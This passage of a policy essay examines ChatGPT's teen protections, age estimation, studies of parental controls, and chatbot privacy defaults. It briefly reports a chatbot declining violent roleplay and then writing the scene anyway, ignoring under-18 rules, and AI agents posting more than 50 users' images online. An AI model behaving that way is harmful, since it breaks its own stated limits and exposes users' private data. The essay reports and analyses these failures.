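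False alarms also do harm beyond wasting parents' time. A teenager whose parents confront her over a dark short story may unlink her account or stop confiding in anyone. OpenAI has kept its alerts about violence narrow, presumably for this reason. *家長控制簡介* (2025), the Chinese edition of OpenAI's launch post, includes an update saying that these alerts are not meant for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. This reduces false alarms, but it will miss the occasional teenager whose general anger is a warning sign.

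Alerting a parent is sometimes the wrong response, even when the alert is accurate. One of the institute's invented teenagers was a 14-year-old with an abusive father, and one of the test messages warned that the father would turn violent if anyone contacted him. A careful reviewer might decide not to send an alert to that home and look for another way to help. The institute's test would count the missing alert as a failure. OpenAI does not explain on its help page what reviewers do when the linked parent is part of the danger.

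Outsiders cannot tell where OpenAI has struck the balance. The institute notes that the company has not published safety data on individual features that would let anyone check its claims. A useful disclosure would include the share of serious cases the system misses, the share of alerts that are false, and the usual delay.

### How ChatGPT answers a teenager in crisis

Most teenagers probably have no parent linked to their account, so for them the model's reply matters more than any alert. An OpenAI representative told Fortune (2026) that the company aimed to make the teen version safe even for families who do not use parental controls.

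The institute tested this with 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers ran the prompts on 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch.

| The reply included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
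| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals comes from the third row. It missed almost as many before the launch, a difference of about six prompts out of 201. The fall in hotline referrals was larger but uneven. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources on 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that did not need them. It both missed warranted referrals and made unnecessary ones, which suggests poor calibration more than a deliberate choice to be cautious or restrained.

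Fried reports OpenAI's objection that its own, much larger data show an increase in hotlines displayed to under-18s over the same period. This does not contradict the institute, which measured the share of serious prompts that got a hotline. The number displayed could rise because more teenagers were in distress, or because ChatGPT was offering hotlines where nobody needed them. However, the institute ran its two rounds of testing one after the other, so changes to the underlying model may account for some of what it attributes to the teen version. It also did not calculate how much its raters agreed.

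Many of the protections worked. ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and it refused explicit sexual and romantic roleplay before and after the launch. The clinical reviewers thought much of its response to crises was sound, and in some areas better than before. For instance, it refused to give a 13-year-old with an eating disorder a minimum calorie count, and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a doctor.

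Other built-in protections failed. ChatGPT sometimes declined a violent roleplay and then wrote the scene anyway. It still replied like a friend, despite OpenAI's rules for under-18s, and several of its answers repeated almost word for word what it had said before the launch. In almost 2,000 prompts, the testers saw two reminders to take a break, both in very long single chats. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats.

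Quiet hours, which a parent has to set, blocked access to ChatGPT as described, although a teenager could get around them by changing a setting on the device. The built-in protections also had mixed results, passing some tests and failing others. A teenager without a linked parent relies entirely on them.

### Knowing who is a teenager

All the tests so far used accounts that ChatGPT treated as belonging to teenagers. If ChatGPT mistakes a child for an adult, the child loses both the content filter and the special rules for under-18s.

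*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four approaches to age assurance: verifying age, for example with documents; estimating it; inferring it; and relying on parents. ChatGPT mainly uses inference, although users who say they are between 13 and 17 go straight to the teen version. The paper also summarises the European Commission's guidelines, which set out several criteria for judging such methods. Accuracy is how well a method tells people above an age limit from those below it. Reliability is whether it keeps working outside the laboratory, and robustness is how well it resists attempts to get around it, particularly by minors.

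The main public figure for ChatGPT's accuracy at estimating age comes from a Wall Street Journal report. The system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. OpenAI keeps refining the system, so the rate may have fallen since. But the average may understate the error rate where the system is most needed. The age a user gives is one of the signals, so a 14-year-old who has registered as 19 may well have a higher than 12% chance of being classed as an adult.

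OpenAI could identify more of these children by classing more doubtful users as teenagers, but it would then misclassify more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have already been placed in the teen version, and that some object on privacy grounds to the steps required to leave it. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so if nine-tenths of them are adults, even a 1% error rate would put more than nine million adults in the wrong version.

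The institute tested the system with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, writing as young adolescents about puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT's replies acknowledged it.

OpenAI answered that it deliberately relies on several signals rather than a single statement, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Users get some added protection in the meantime, though less than in the teen version. If so, a seven-day test was too short to show that such accounts never move to the teen version. It is also sensible not to act on one sentence, since an adult may be writing a story or asking a question for a child.

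But the test does show that a 13-year-old can give her age repeatedly and still spend at least a week without the full protections. The institute saw no change in the safeguards during that week, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in January that it uses the safer version when it is unsure. Mistaking a child for an adult is also much worse than the reverse, because the child may discuss self-harm under rules meant for adults, while an adult mistaken for a child has to take a selfie or show a document.

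Replies that acknowledge a user's age can also mislead parents. A father who sees his daughter get an answer suited to a 13-year-old may reasonably think the teen protections are on. The account settings show whether OpenAI has added them.

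## Do safety settings reduce harm?

A setting can work as described without making a teenager any safer. For example, quiet hours may block ChatGPT at 10 p.m., but a fourteen-year-old may then spend two hours on another app. To learn whether a setting reduces harm, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same children without it, and few studies come close to showing this.

### Many studies, weak evidence

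Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2023), in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*, reviewed studies published in English from 2010 to early 2021. They searched five databases and got 1,656 results, then removed duplicates, studies with unclear methods, and studies that tested software without involving any families. Of the 40 studies left, 30 reported what happened when parents used parental controls.

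| What the studies reported | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 17 | Less exposure to sexual content, less cyberbullying |
| No change | 12 | Children got round the control |
| Lost opportunities | 6 | Less freedom to socialise online |
| Harm | 8 | Family conflict, loss of trust |

(The rows add up to 43 because some studies reported more than one kind of result.)

Most of the 30 studies were surveys that questioned families only once, so the count of seventeen to eight in favour of parental controls does not establish that the controls work. If children with a filter see less pornography, the cause may be the filter or other supervision by their parents, such as keeping the computer in the kitchen. Pupils at an Australian school saw much less pornography after the school introduced a control app, but it had also started media literacy lessons and made its punishments harsher,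 so the app's effect can't be separated from the effects of those changes.

The benefits were also generally small. In a European survey, filters explained less than 0.5% of the variation in teenagers' exposure to sexual material, and none of it in Britain. The evidence that controls do harm comes mostly from interviews and app reviews, which show that controls sometimes cause arguments but can't show how often.

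No study in the review by Stoilova and colleagues checked whether a parental control did what parents wanted it to do. Only one compared children's online experiences before and after their parents used controls, and it found no effect. The reviewers concluded that the evidence does not support the claims made for these tools, which is weaker than concluding that the tools fail.

Things had not improved much by December 2025, when Yap, Fokas and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions*, sorted 70 ways of helping young people to manage their phones and social media by the strength of the evidence. They put 18 in a group they called "widely adopted but unevaluated", which includes the limits, blocks and monitoring tools that platforms offer. Approaches with better evidence had mostly stayed inside small research trials. Few researchers had followed anyone for more than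 six months, and where they had, the effects often faded. (The team read only the first 100 Google Scholar results for each kind of approach, so it may have missed some evaluations.)

### Project MYST

Meta itself has studied parental supervision. Its Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends) surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents with the University of Chicago during the 2023–24 school year. Meta did not publish the results, which came out in February 2026 at a trial in Los Angeles. A young woman called Kaley was suing Meta and YouTube over harm she blamed on their platforms, and her lawyer cited the survey as evidence that Meta had known of potential harms and not disclosed them.

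According to testimony reported by ProPakistani (2026), the survey found hardly any connection between what parents did or what the household was like and how attentive teenagers said they were to their own social media use. Attentiveness here means roughly how aware teenagers are of their use and how well they can control it. Parents' and teenagers' answers gave the same result. Teenagers with stressful lives reported more trouble moderating their use.

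Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction* reported this as a finding that controls do not work. The survey cannot show that, because nobody assigned supervision to some families and withheld it from others. The Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study* reports a further result. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified as a paid expert for New Mexico in its case against Meta, told jurors that heavy users were more likely to have parents who were trying to limit their use. She offered this in defence of parents, and it is a good defence, but it also means that heavy use can lead parents to supervise more, which can hide any benefit of the supervision.

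Surveys can miss a large benefit from supervision if parents are more likely to supervise teenagers who are already at risk. Suppose, for example, that 400 of 1,000 teenagers are prone to compulsive use, and that worried parents supervise 300 of them, while only 200 of the other 600 are supervised. Suppose also that supervision cuts the share of prone teenagers who lose control of their use from 90% to 30%, and that none of the other 600 lose control. Then 90 of the 500 supervised teenagers lose control (30% of 300), and so do 90 of the 500 unsupervised ones (90% of 100). A survey would find no link between supervision and control, although supervision had prevented 180 cases.

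The real figures may be very different, and MYST's results are equally consistent with supervision having no effect. The survey also covered parental monitoring in general. If Instagram's supervision tool was on for fewer than one teenager in ten, as in 2022, fewer than 100 of the 1,000 would have had it, so the survey provides little evidence about that tool.

Meta generally responds to the charge that its platforms harm teenagers by saying that other things matter more. It cites a 2023 study of 17 measures that pointed instead to in-person bullying, lack of family support and unhappiness with school work. This fits MYST's finding about stress, but it does not show whether supervision helps. If anything, it weakens the case for the parental controls Meta recommends, because a time limit does nothing about bullying at school.

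### Telling parents worked better than offering them software

The one before-and-after study in the 2023 review was an experiment in Chile, and it is still among the best evidence there is. Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2018), in *Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use*, worked with 7,707 parents whose children, aged about 12 to 14, had just received a free computer and a year of free internet from the government. The families were poor and the children had good grades. They were online for about three hours a day, and more than three-quarters of the parents thought this was too much or wished they could control it better. (Gallego and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020.)

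The researchers randomly assigned parents to four groups and sent each parent a weekly text message for 14 weeks. One group's messages expressed only a general hope that the child was making good use of the laptop. Another group was also told how many megabytes the child had downloaded that week, and whether this was more or less than a typical child. A third was offered help with installing the parental controls in Windows 8, and a fourth got both the download information and the offer of help.

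Messages telling parents about their children's internet use reduced that use by 6–10%, which the researchers estimated at about eight minutes a day, and the reduction continued after the messages stopped. Use fell mainly among the heaviest users and after messages saying that a child's use was above average. Offering parents control software had no significant effect. Only about 15% of the parents who received the offer installed the software with the researchers' help.

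Because so few families installed the software, the experiment is better evidence about offering it than about using it. If the software had cut use by a tenth in the homes that installed it, average use across everyone offered it would have fallen by only 1.5%, probably too little to detect. To match the 6% fall from information, it would have had to cut use by about 40% in those homes. The researchers also looked separately at the 564 families who installed it and found no drop in use in the following days. That is evidence against the software, but parents chose when to install it, and some may have done so just as use was rising.

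The two treatments also required very different amounts of effort from parents. One group received the numbers automatically, and nearly all of those parents got at least one message. The software required a phone call, an installation and then someone to manage it. So the experiment compared something close to a default with something close to an opt-in, as well as information with control.

The study measured its outcome in megabytes, which are a poor measure of harm because a child can spend half an hour less online and still meet the same bully. The result is also from 2014 and concerns Windows 8, so it doesn't settle how well a current phone's controls work.

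### A month of restrictions in Britain

In May 2026 some British families tried much stricter rules for a month. The government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired the research company Savanta to interview 309 households with a child aged 13 to 17 before and after that month. DSIT's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes three groups in which parents used the controls on their children's devices to set a different restriction: 15 minutes a day on each social media app, no social media from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or no social media apps at all. A fourth group of 78 households changed nothing.

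It would be easy to take this for a randomised trial, but families joined the group they felt most comfortable with. They also reported the results themselves, and Savanta did not check anyone's phone. DSIT warns that the study cannot establish causes. Its best numbers are about who kept to the rules:

| Rule | Kept completely | Mostly kept, with changes | Not kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes per app per day | 32 | 28 | 15 |
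| No social media overnight | 53 | 23 | 5 |
| Apps removed | 51 | 19 | 3 |

Of the 229 families, 136 (59%) did everything they had agreed to. The families were volunteers who had chosen their rule, received written instructions, knew the rule would end in a month and could earn up to £100. Families who find the same setting on their own would probably be less likely to follow through.

The overnight curfew brought the most consistent reports of better sleep. Many teenagers shifted their app use to earlier in the evening and the morning, but stopped using the apps when they should have been asleep. Families who removed the apps reported the largest falls in social media use and better concentration, but also the most loneliness among teenagers, because their classmates were still on Snapchat. The 15-minute limit caused constant bargaining. In all three groups, some teenagers moved to tablets,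 laptops and old phones, or replaced social media with television and games.

The study period included exams, a half-term holiday and good weather, any of which could have changed how teenagers slept or spent their time. The reports about sleep are still fairly believable, because the curfew directly limited use at night, and teenagers in the unrestricted group often described scrolling late and doing nothing about it. A school-based randomised trial in Bradford will restrict whole classes at once, which should give better evidence and keep any one teenager from being the only one missing from the group chat.

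One 13-year-old described a limit that he or she could dismiss. It worked for a few days, and then the child "kept pressing ignore".

### What goes wrong in a chatbot conversation

Time limits suit products whose main risk is overuse. A chatbot can also give a bad answer in the first minute, and a filter may not recognise it.

For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 a dozen short exchanges between a child and a chatbot. In one, the child asks whether climbing on the roof would give a better view of the stars. The exchange involves no banned topic, but a reply can sound helpful while undercutting what the parents have taught the child about safety. Most of the parents worried about chatbots that missed what lay behind a question, and about questions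 that hinted at harmful intentions.

Existing controls mostly govern whether, when and where a child can use AI. The parents wanted the chatbot to explain its refusals, ask what the child meant, correct misunderstandings, use language suited to the child's age and refer the child to a person when that was better. These are all ways of answering, so a company has to build them into the model before any parent can switch them on. The parents also wanted answers that fit their own family's values, which does require a setting.

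The study is a limited guide to today's products. A language model wrote the exchanges, and the researchers picked ones that would worry some parents. Each was a single question and answer, and none came from ChatGPT for Teens, which did not exist yet. The interviews therefore show what kinds of risk a control can miss, but not how often it misses them.

Single exchanges also don't show harm that builds up slowly. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers or concern them. Some described how comfort from a companion chatbot had grown into dependence that harmed their friendships and school work. Knowing that the chatbot was artificial did not protect them from guilt or grief, so reminders that ChatGPT is an AI may not help much. People who post about a problem are a poor sample of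 all users, so the study can't show how common dependence is. But dependence can develop without any single message looking alarming, and a parent alert that looks for alarming messages would then miss it.

Safety alerts designed around what parents say they want might go off too often and still miss problems that develop slowly. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed real Character.AI conversations to parents and to experts in child development. Parents tended to judge a conversation risky as soon as suicide or flirting came up, while the experts looked for repetition and growing dependence.

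None of this measures whether a chatbot's parental controls reduce harm. A company could test that with an experiment like the Chilean one. OpenAI, for example, could invite a randomly chosen half of teenagers' parents to link accounts, leave everyone's default protections on, and compare all the invited families, including the many who ignored the invitation, with the rest. It would have to measure distress outside ChatGPT, because linked teenagers might stop telling the chatbot that they were in trouble, and its records would then show fewer crises even if just as many occurred.

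### What monitoring can cost

Teenagers often feel that a control is a judgement on them. Yu and colleagues cite research in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star, with complaints about damage to their relationship with their parents. Angry children are surely more likely to write a review, so this figure doesn't show how most children feel. But in interviews in the 2023 review, both children and parents also described conflict and a loss of trust.

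A Latvian study in that review followed families for a year and found that parental controls predicted more compulsive internet use later. The researchers attributed this to overly strict parenting. But parents may have installed the controls because they already saw signs of a problem, just as such signs may have led to supervision in MYST.

Evasion creates problems beyond making the control useless. In some of the British families that removed apps, teenagers turned to an old phone or a browser, parents took away the spare devices or changed the PIN, and the pattern repeated. With chatbots, a teenager can also switch to another company's product. If she responds to quiet hours on ChatGPT by using a companion app with weaker protections, she is worse off even though the setting worked.

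A parent can't secretly link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, because the teenager has to accept the link. But parents have other ways to monitor their children. The Digital Wellness Lab, which studies children's use of media, reports that 49% of parents of children aged 5 to 11 look at the child's call records or text messages. The California State Assembly paper lists commercial tools that scan messages, emails and saved photos. A parent who secretly reads a teenager's chats may learn something important, but then has to either stay silent about it or admit how they found out. If the teenager discovers the secret reading first, she has a good reason to hide things more carefully.

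Some teenagers are in danger from a parent, like the invented 14-year-old with an abusive father in the tests of ChatGPT's alerts. Even a bare list of topics could reveal to hostile parents that their daughter is gay. It would be very valuable to know how often this happens, but the closest evidence here is a disagreement between parents and experts in the Character.AI interviews. Parents wanted notifications about sensitive subjects such as sex and drugs, and worried about chatbots whose values on sexual identity differed from the family's. Experts wanted to involve parents only in a crisis, with better links to professional help. Broader alerts would help supportive parents catch more problems, but they would also expose more teenagers to hostile or abusive parents, and a company usually can't tell which kind of parent it is alerting. This seems a strong reason to keep alerts narrow and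 to have someone other than a parent to call.

Controls can also make parents less careful. Parent Zone's *Are online safety tools giving us false hope?* reviewed eight services, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Switching on every safety tool took an average of 79 minutes per service, or more than ten hours for all eight. A parent who has done all this may well feel that the job is done, but 29% of the tools had changed within the previous year, so some may no longer work as they did when the parent set them up. If a father has received no alert, he might not ask his withdrawn teenager what is wrong, and tests of the software would not detect that harm.

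### Multiplying the links

For an alert to prevent harm, several things have to go right in turn. The teenager must have the protection, the system must notice the danger, someone must respond, and the response must help. If these shares are independent, they multiply:

share of harm averted = share covered × share of risky events detected × share where someone responds × effect of the response

The table compares an opt-in alert for parents with a default for all teen accounts, in which the chatbot recognises a crisis and urges the teenager to contact a crisis line or a trusted adult. Under the default, the teenager is the one who has to respond.

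| Illustrative numbers | Opt-in alert | Default reply |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 10% | 90% |
| Detected | 60% | 70% |
| Someone responds | 80% | 20% |
| Response averts the harm | 50% | 30% |
| **Harm averted** | **2.4%** | **3.8%** |

Three of the four coverage and detection figures have some basis. OpenAI's age estimate reportedly classified about 88% of minors correctly, and ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in 74% of the test prompts that needed one. The 10% for the alert is the upper limit of what Instagram had reached by the end of 2022. All the other figures are guesses. The guess for the alert is generous, because alerts rarely arrived in tests.

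Out of 1,000 serious episodes, the alert covers 100 and detects 60 of them. A parent responds in 48 of those, and 24 end better as a result. The default reply averts about 38 of the 1,000, although most teenagers ignore it and it often fails to help those who pay attention to it.

Because the factors multiply, raising any one of them by a tenth raises the result by a tenth. They differ in how much room they have to rise. This is what happens if one factor becomes perfect and the others stay as they were:

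| Factor raised to 100% | Opt-in alert | Default reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Covered | 24% | 4.2% |
| Detected | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| Someone responds | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Response averts the harm | 4.8% | 12.6% |

Improving the detector behind an opt-in alert can therefore raise the figure from 2.4% to at most 4.0%. Getting more families to link accounts would raise it far more. The default reply's weak point is that a distressed teenager may not use the phone number it gives, so research would be useful there.

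Which of the two averts more harm depends on the guesses. The alert overtakes the default once about 16% of teenagers have linked accounts, or if only one teenager in ten acts on the reply. Whatever the guesses, an alert that covers 10% of the risk can avert at most 10% of the harm. At Snapchat's linking rate of 0.7%, this alert would avert less than 0.2%. The two can also be used together, and if they work independently, they would avert about 6% of the harm.

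Some defaults, such as a chatbot's refusal to describe a method of self-harm, don't require anyone to respond, so the third factor is 100%. With the same coverage and detection as the default reply, a refusal that averted harm in only one case in ten would still avert it in 6.3% of cases overall. It might avert less if the teenager could easily find the method elsewhere.

The formula can overstate the benefit of monitoring because it assumes that a parent's response never makes things worse. Suppose that the home is hostile in a tenth of the 48 episodes where a parent responds, and that responses in those homes make things worse as often as responses in other homes make them better. The net benefit then falls from 24 episodes to about 19. That net figure would still look acceptable on a company's dashboard, even though the alerts had hurt a few teenagers.

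The factors also affect each other. Teenagers whose families link accounts may be less likely to be in danger, and teenagers who know about an alert may say less. Either effect would put the alert's true figure below 2.4%.

### When controls do help

Controls are most likely to reduce harm when they tell parents something new. In Chile, the messages had their largest effect on parents who had not thought their child was online too much, even though the child was a heavy user. Parents who don't know that their teenager talks to a chatbot are in much the same position, but an opt-in alert is least likely to reach them.

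A rule works better when it is enforced automatically. The British families found the curfew easiest to keep because the phone enforced it and nobody had to decide anything at nine o'clock. A limit that could be extended on request wore parents down. Families also did better when both parents backed the rule and had dealt with other devices, such as the tablet and the old phone. The curfew also targeted one specific problem, lost sleep, which is a more realistic goal for a setting than making the internet safe.

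Briefly interrupting users before social media opens may help more than blocking access. Yap and colleagues count apps that do this among the approaches most ready for wider use, along with light guidance that helps parents discuss and negotiate limits. The evidence for both mostly covers less than three months, and a pause suits habitual scrolling better than a crisis.

Children seem to follow rules better when they have had a say in them. A study of ten children aged two to six in South Korea and the United States found this for settings that the family chose together. The British teenagers said something similar about being consulted, and teenagers have many more ways than young children to get round a rule they think is unfair.

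Finally, parental controls work better as part of broader parental involvement. A Spanish survey in the 2023 review found that parental supervision was more closely tied to less cyberbullying than control software was. An American study of adolescent girls who had been maltreated is more telling because these girls were at high risk. Those whose parents were actively involved in their online safety had less exposure to sexual content and received fewer sexual solicitations, while control software alone made no difference.

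## What do privacy settings teach about choice and defaults?

Companies have published privacy policies for more than thirty years, so the record of what happens when users have to protect themselves is much longer for privacy than for parental controls. Privacy is also a simpler case, because the person who has to find the setting is usually an adult protecting themselves, who doesn't have to persuade a reluctant teenager or link a second account. If adults also leave privacy settings alone, busy parents can't be the only reason for the low adoption of parental controls.

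### Solove's argument against privacy self-management

American privacy law relies heavily on privacy self-management, which means giving people notices and choices and leaving the decisions to them. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2013) argued that people's consent to the use of their data is often not meaningful. In a passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier (2013) reproduced in *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent*, Solove calls self-management "laudable and necessary" but says lawmakers ask too much of it.

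Hardly anyone reads the notices, which is part of the problem. Solove makes the more interesting claim that even well-informed, rational people would fail to manage their own privacy. Public Citizen's *Solove Paper on Privacy Self-Management vs. Paternalism* reprints an early abstract that gives two of his reasons.

One problem is scale, because too many companies collect data for anyone to manage each of them. Parents of the teenagers in the California State Assembly paper, with their 40 apps, face the same problem. Even a single company can take a lot of work. Stanford researchers had to read six documents to find out what OpenAI does with people's chats.

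The other is aggregation. Privacy harms often come from combining pieces of data that each seemed harmless when the person shared them. A woman might ask a chatbot about nausea on Monday, her employer's leave policy on Wednesday and a bigger flat on Saturday. Each question reveals little, but together they suggest that she is pregnant. She never had a chance to decide whether to disclose that.

People also can't weigh uses of their data that don't exist yet. Someone who put holiday photos on Facebook in 2012 couldn't have considered whether Meta should use them to train generative AI models, as it now does with posts, photos and captions.

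In later work, Solove added that neglecting one's privacy settings can be rational, since managing them is an endless job. An untouched setting is therefore poor evidence that its owner doesn't care about privacy.

### The reply that removing choice is paternalistic

The main objection is that the obvious alternative to relying on consent, banning certain uses of data outright, is worse. A ban would override people who understand the trade and want it. Some like personalised services, and some would rather give up data than pay money. Paternalistic rules deny people's freedom to choose even more directly than empty consent does, which is why Solove calls the problem a dilemma.

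The objection is strong against bans but much weaker against changing a default, which people can still change back, as they can with ChatGPT's memory feature. A company has to set some default, and if most people never change it, the company has in effect already decided for them. A law requiring the opposite default would only replace the company's decision about those people.

Solove's later paper, *Murky Consent* (2024), proposes keeping consent but limiting what it permits. It borrows from the legal scholar Heidi Hurd the idea that consent works "moral magic", turning wrongful conduct into acceptable conduct. Solove thinks most consent to data use is too fictional to have that effect. He would let it grant only a weak and restricted licence, with legal limits on what a company can do whatever people agree to.

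### Three ways of asking the same question

Online advertising has tried several designs for letting people refuse tracking, and they produced wildly different results.

Few people find the opt-out in the advertising industry's AdChoices programme. A person has to notice a small icon in the corner of an advert and follow it to another page to opt out. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions went to people who had opted out.

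Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. The apps must use a standard prompt, on which the two answers are about equally easy to tap. In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry estimated that around 4% of American users allowed tracking. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, counted only people who had seen a prompt and found that a little under half of them allowed it. As with parental controls, the rate depends a good deal on who is counted. By either measure, far more people refused tracking than had ever used AdChoices.

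The third design is Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that asks every site a user visits not to sell or share their data. A user sets it once. Some browsers, including Brave and DuckDuckGo's, send it by default, while in an ordinary Firefox window the user must turn it on, so uptake depends heavily on which browser a person uses.

| Design | What the user has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
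| AdChoices | Find the icon and opt out | 0.23% of US ad impressions |
| App Tracking Transparency | Answer a prompt in each app | Between about half and nearly all refuse |
| Global Privacy Control | Set it once, or choose a browser that sends it | Depends on the browser's default |

A single opt-out switch is useful only if companies have to obey it. The browser signal Do Not Track failed because sites were free to ignore it, and most did. California treats a later signal, Global Privacy Control, as a legally valid opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, including that it had ignored the signal.

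Refusals on the iPhone affected advertisers. Meta said in early 2022 that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. But tracking continued. Companies put more effort into statistical estimates of which adverts worked, and *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) found that some apps worked around the missing identifier by recognising a phone from its other characteristics. A user who taps "no" can't see this. Apple also wrote the question and decided what counted as tracking, while running its own advertising business. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over how it implemented the policy.

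### Why the same preference gives different results

People already cared about tracking before April 2021. Privacy settings differ in how many people they reach and in what happens to the people they don't reach.

Defaults can have a large effect on how many chatbot users opt out of training. Suppose that 600 of a chatbot's 1,000 users would prefer that the company not train its models on their chats, and the other 400 don't mind. If training is on by default and the switch is in a menu, the 600 have to know about the switch and bother to use it. Grosse and Ebert (2025) found in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* that 14% of regular chatbot users in Britain knew they could opt out of training. If 14% of the 600 know and half of those act, 42 people opt out.

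| Design | Users whose chats the company trains on |
|---|---|
| On by default, switch in a menu | 958 |
| Everyone has to answer a neutral question | 400 |
| Off by default, switch in a menu | 28 |

(The last row applies the same 14% and one-half to the 400 who don't mind.)

The company could report that 96%, 40% or 3% of its users "chose" to share their chats, even though their preferences would be identical in all three cases. People who object to sharing are probably more likely than others to look for the switch, which would raise the 42 somewhat, but only an enormous difference would close the gap.

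The result is also a reason not to read too much into privacy-friendly defaults. With training off by default, 372 people who would have been happy to help don't. Only the question that everyone has to answer comes close to measuring what people want. Answering it once takes only a moment's attention, but answering it for every app is too much to ask, which is the argument for a signal that applies everywhere.

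### Who trains on chats by default

Chatbot makers have mostly chosen the option in the first row of that table. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default.

| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | Way to opt out | Minors' chats |
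|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently | Not specified | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Yes, after a change in 2025 | Yes | Under-18s may not have accounts |
| Google | Yes | Yes, though not clearly explained | Only if the teenager opts in |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Probably included |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Excluded for signed-in users |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Probably included |

"All six" slightly overstates the evidence. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, about using people's content to improve its AI models. They also inferred that teenagers are "probably included" when a company admits them and describes no separate treatment for them. That inference fits OpenAI's defaults for teenagers with linked accounts, which include model training.

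Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, does not train on organisations' data unless they opt in. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system. The difference has ordinary commercial reasons, since businesses have trade secrets and lawyers, but it shows that an off-by-default setting is practical when the customer has some bargaining power.

Developers defend the consumer default by citing benefits for everyone. Microsoft says real conversations help its model serve more languages and cultures. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", wording that King and colleagues see as a way to make people feel guilty for opting out. The benefit may well be real, and a model that learned only from people who sought out an opt-in switch would learn from an unrepresentative group. But a company that needs a broad sample can ask every user directly, so the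 argument doesn't show that silence should count as consent.

Little had changed by late 2026. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots still train on consumer conversations by default. *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google had just begun doing the same with photos and other material people upload through Search, again with an opt-out. Some services, however, train only with permission, several offer temporary chats that aren't used for training, and Apple processes what it can on the device itself.

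Privacy settings are harder to find in some chatbots than in others. Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* compared six chatbots in 2026 and found ChatGPT's settings the most straightforward. Others put theirs several menus deep, and some had no meaningful opt-out. The newsletter Big Technology described the settings as somewhat hard to find and gave directions for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

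An opt-out from training also covers less than users may assume. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted more than 50 ChatGPT users' images online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). Barrett's article used the leak to tell readers how to opt out of training. That is sensible general advice, but whether it would have protected those images depends on how the agents got them. Either way, only OpenAI can keep its agents from publishing users' pictures.

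### Anthropic's pop-up

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats with Claude only if they had explicitly agreed. It changed this policy on 28 August 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave people on its free and paid consumer plans until 8 October to choose whether to allow training. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps the chats of people who allow training for up to five years and everyone else's for 30 days. It does not train on chats that users delete. The change did not apply to business, government or education customers.

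Like Apple's prompt, this one required every existing user to respond, but its layout was different. *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), describes a prominent "Accept" button above a smaller training switch that was already on. Anyone who pressed "Accept" without turning the switch off agreed to training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, therefore recorded the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

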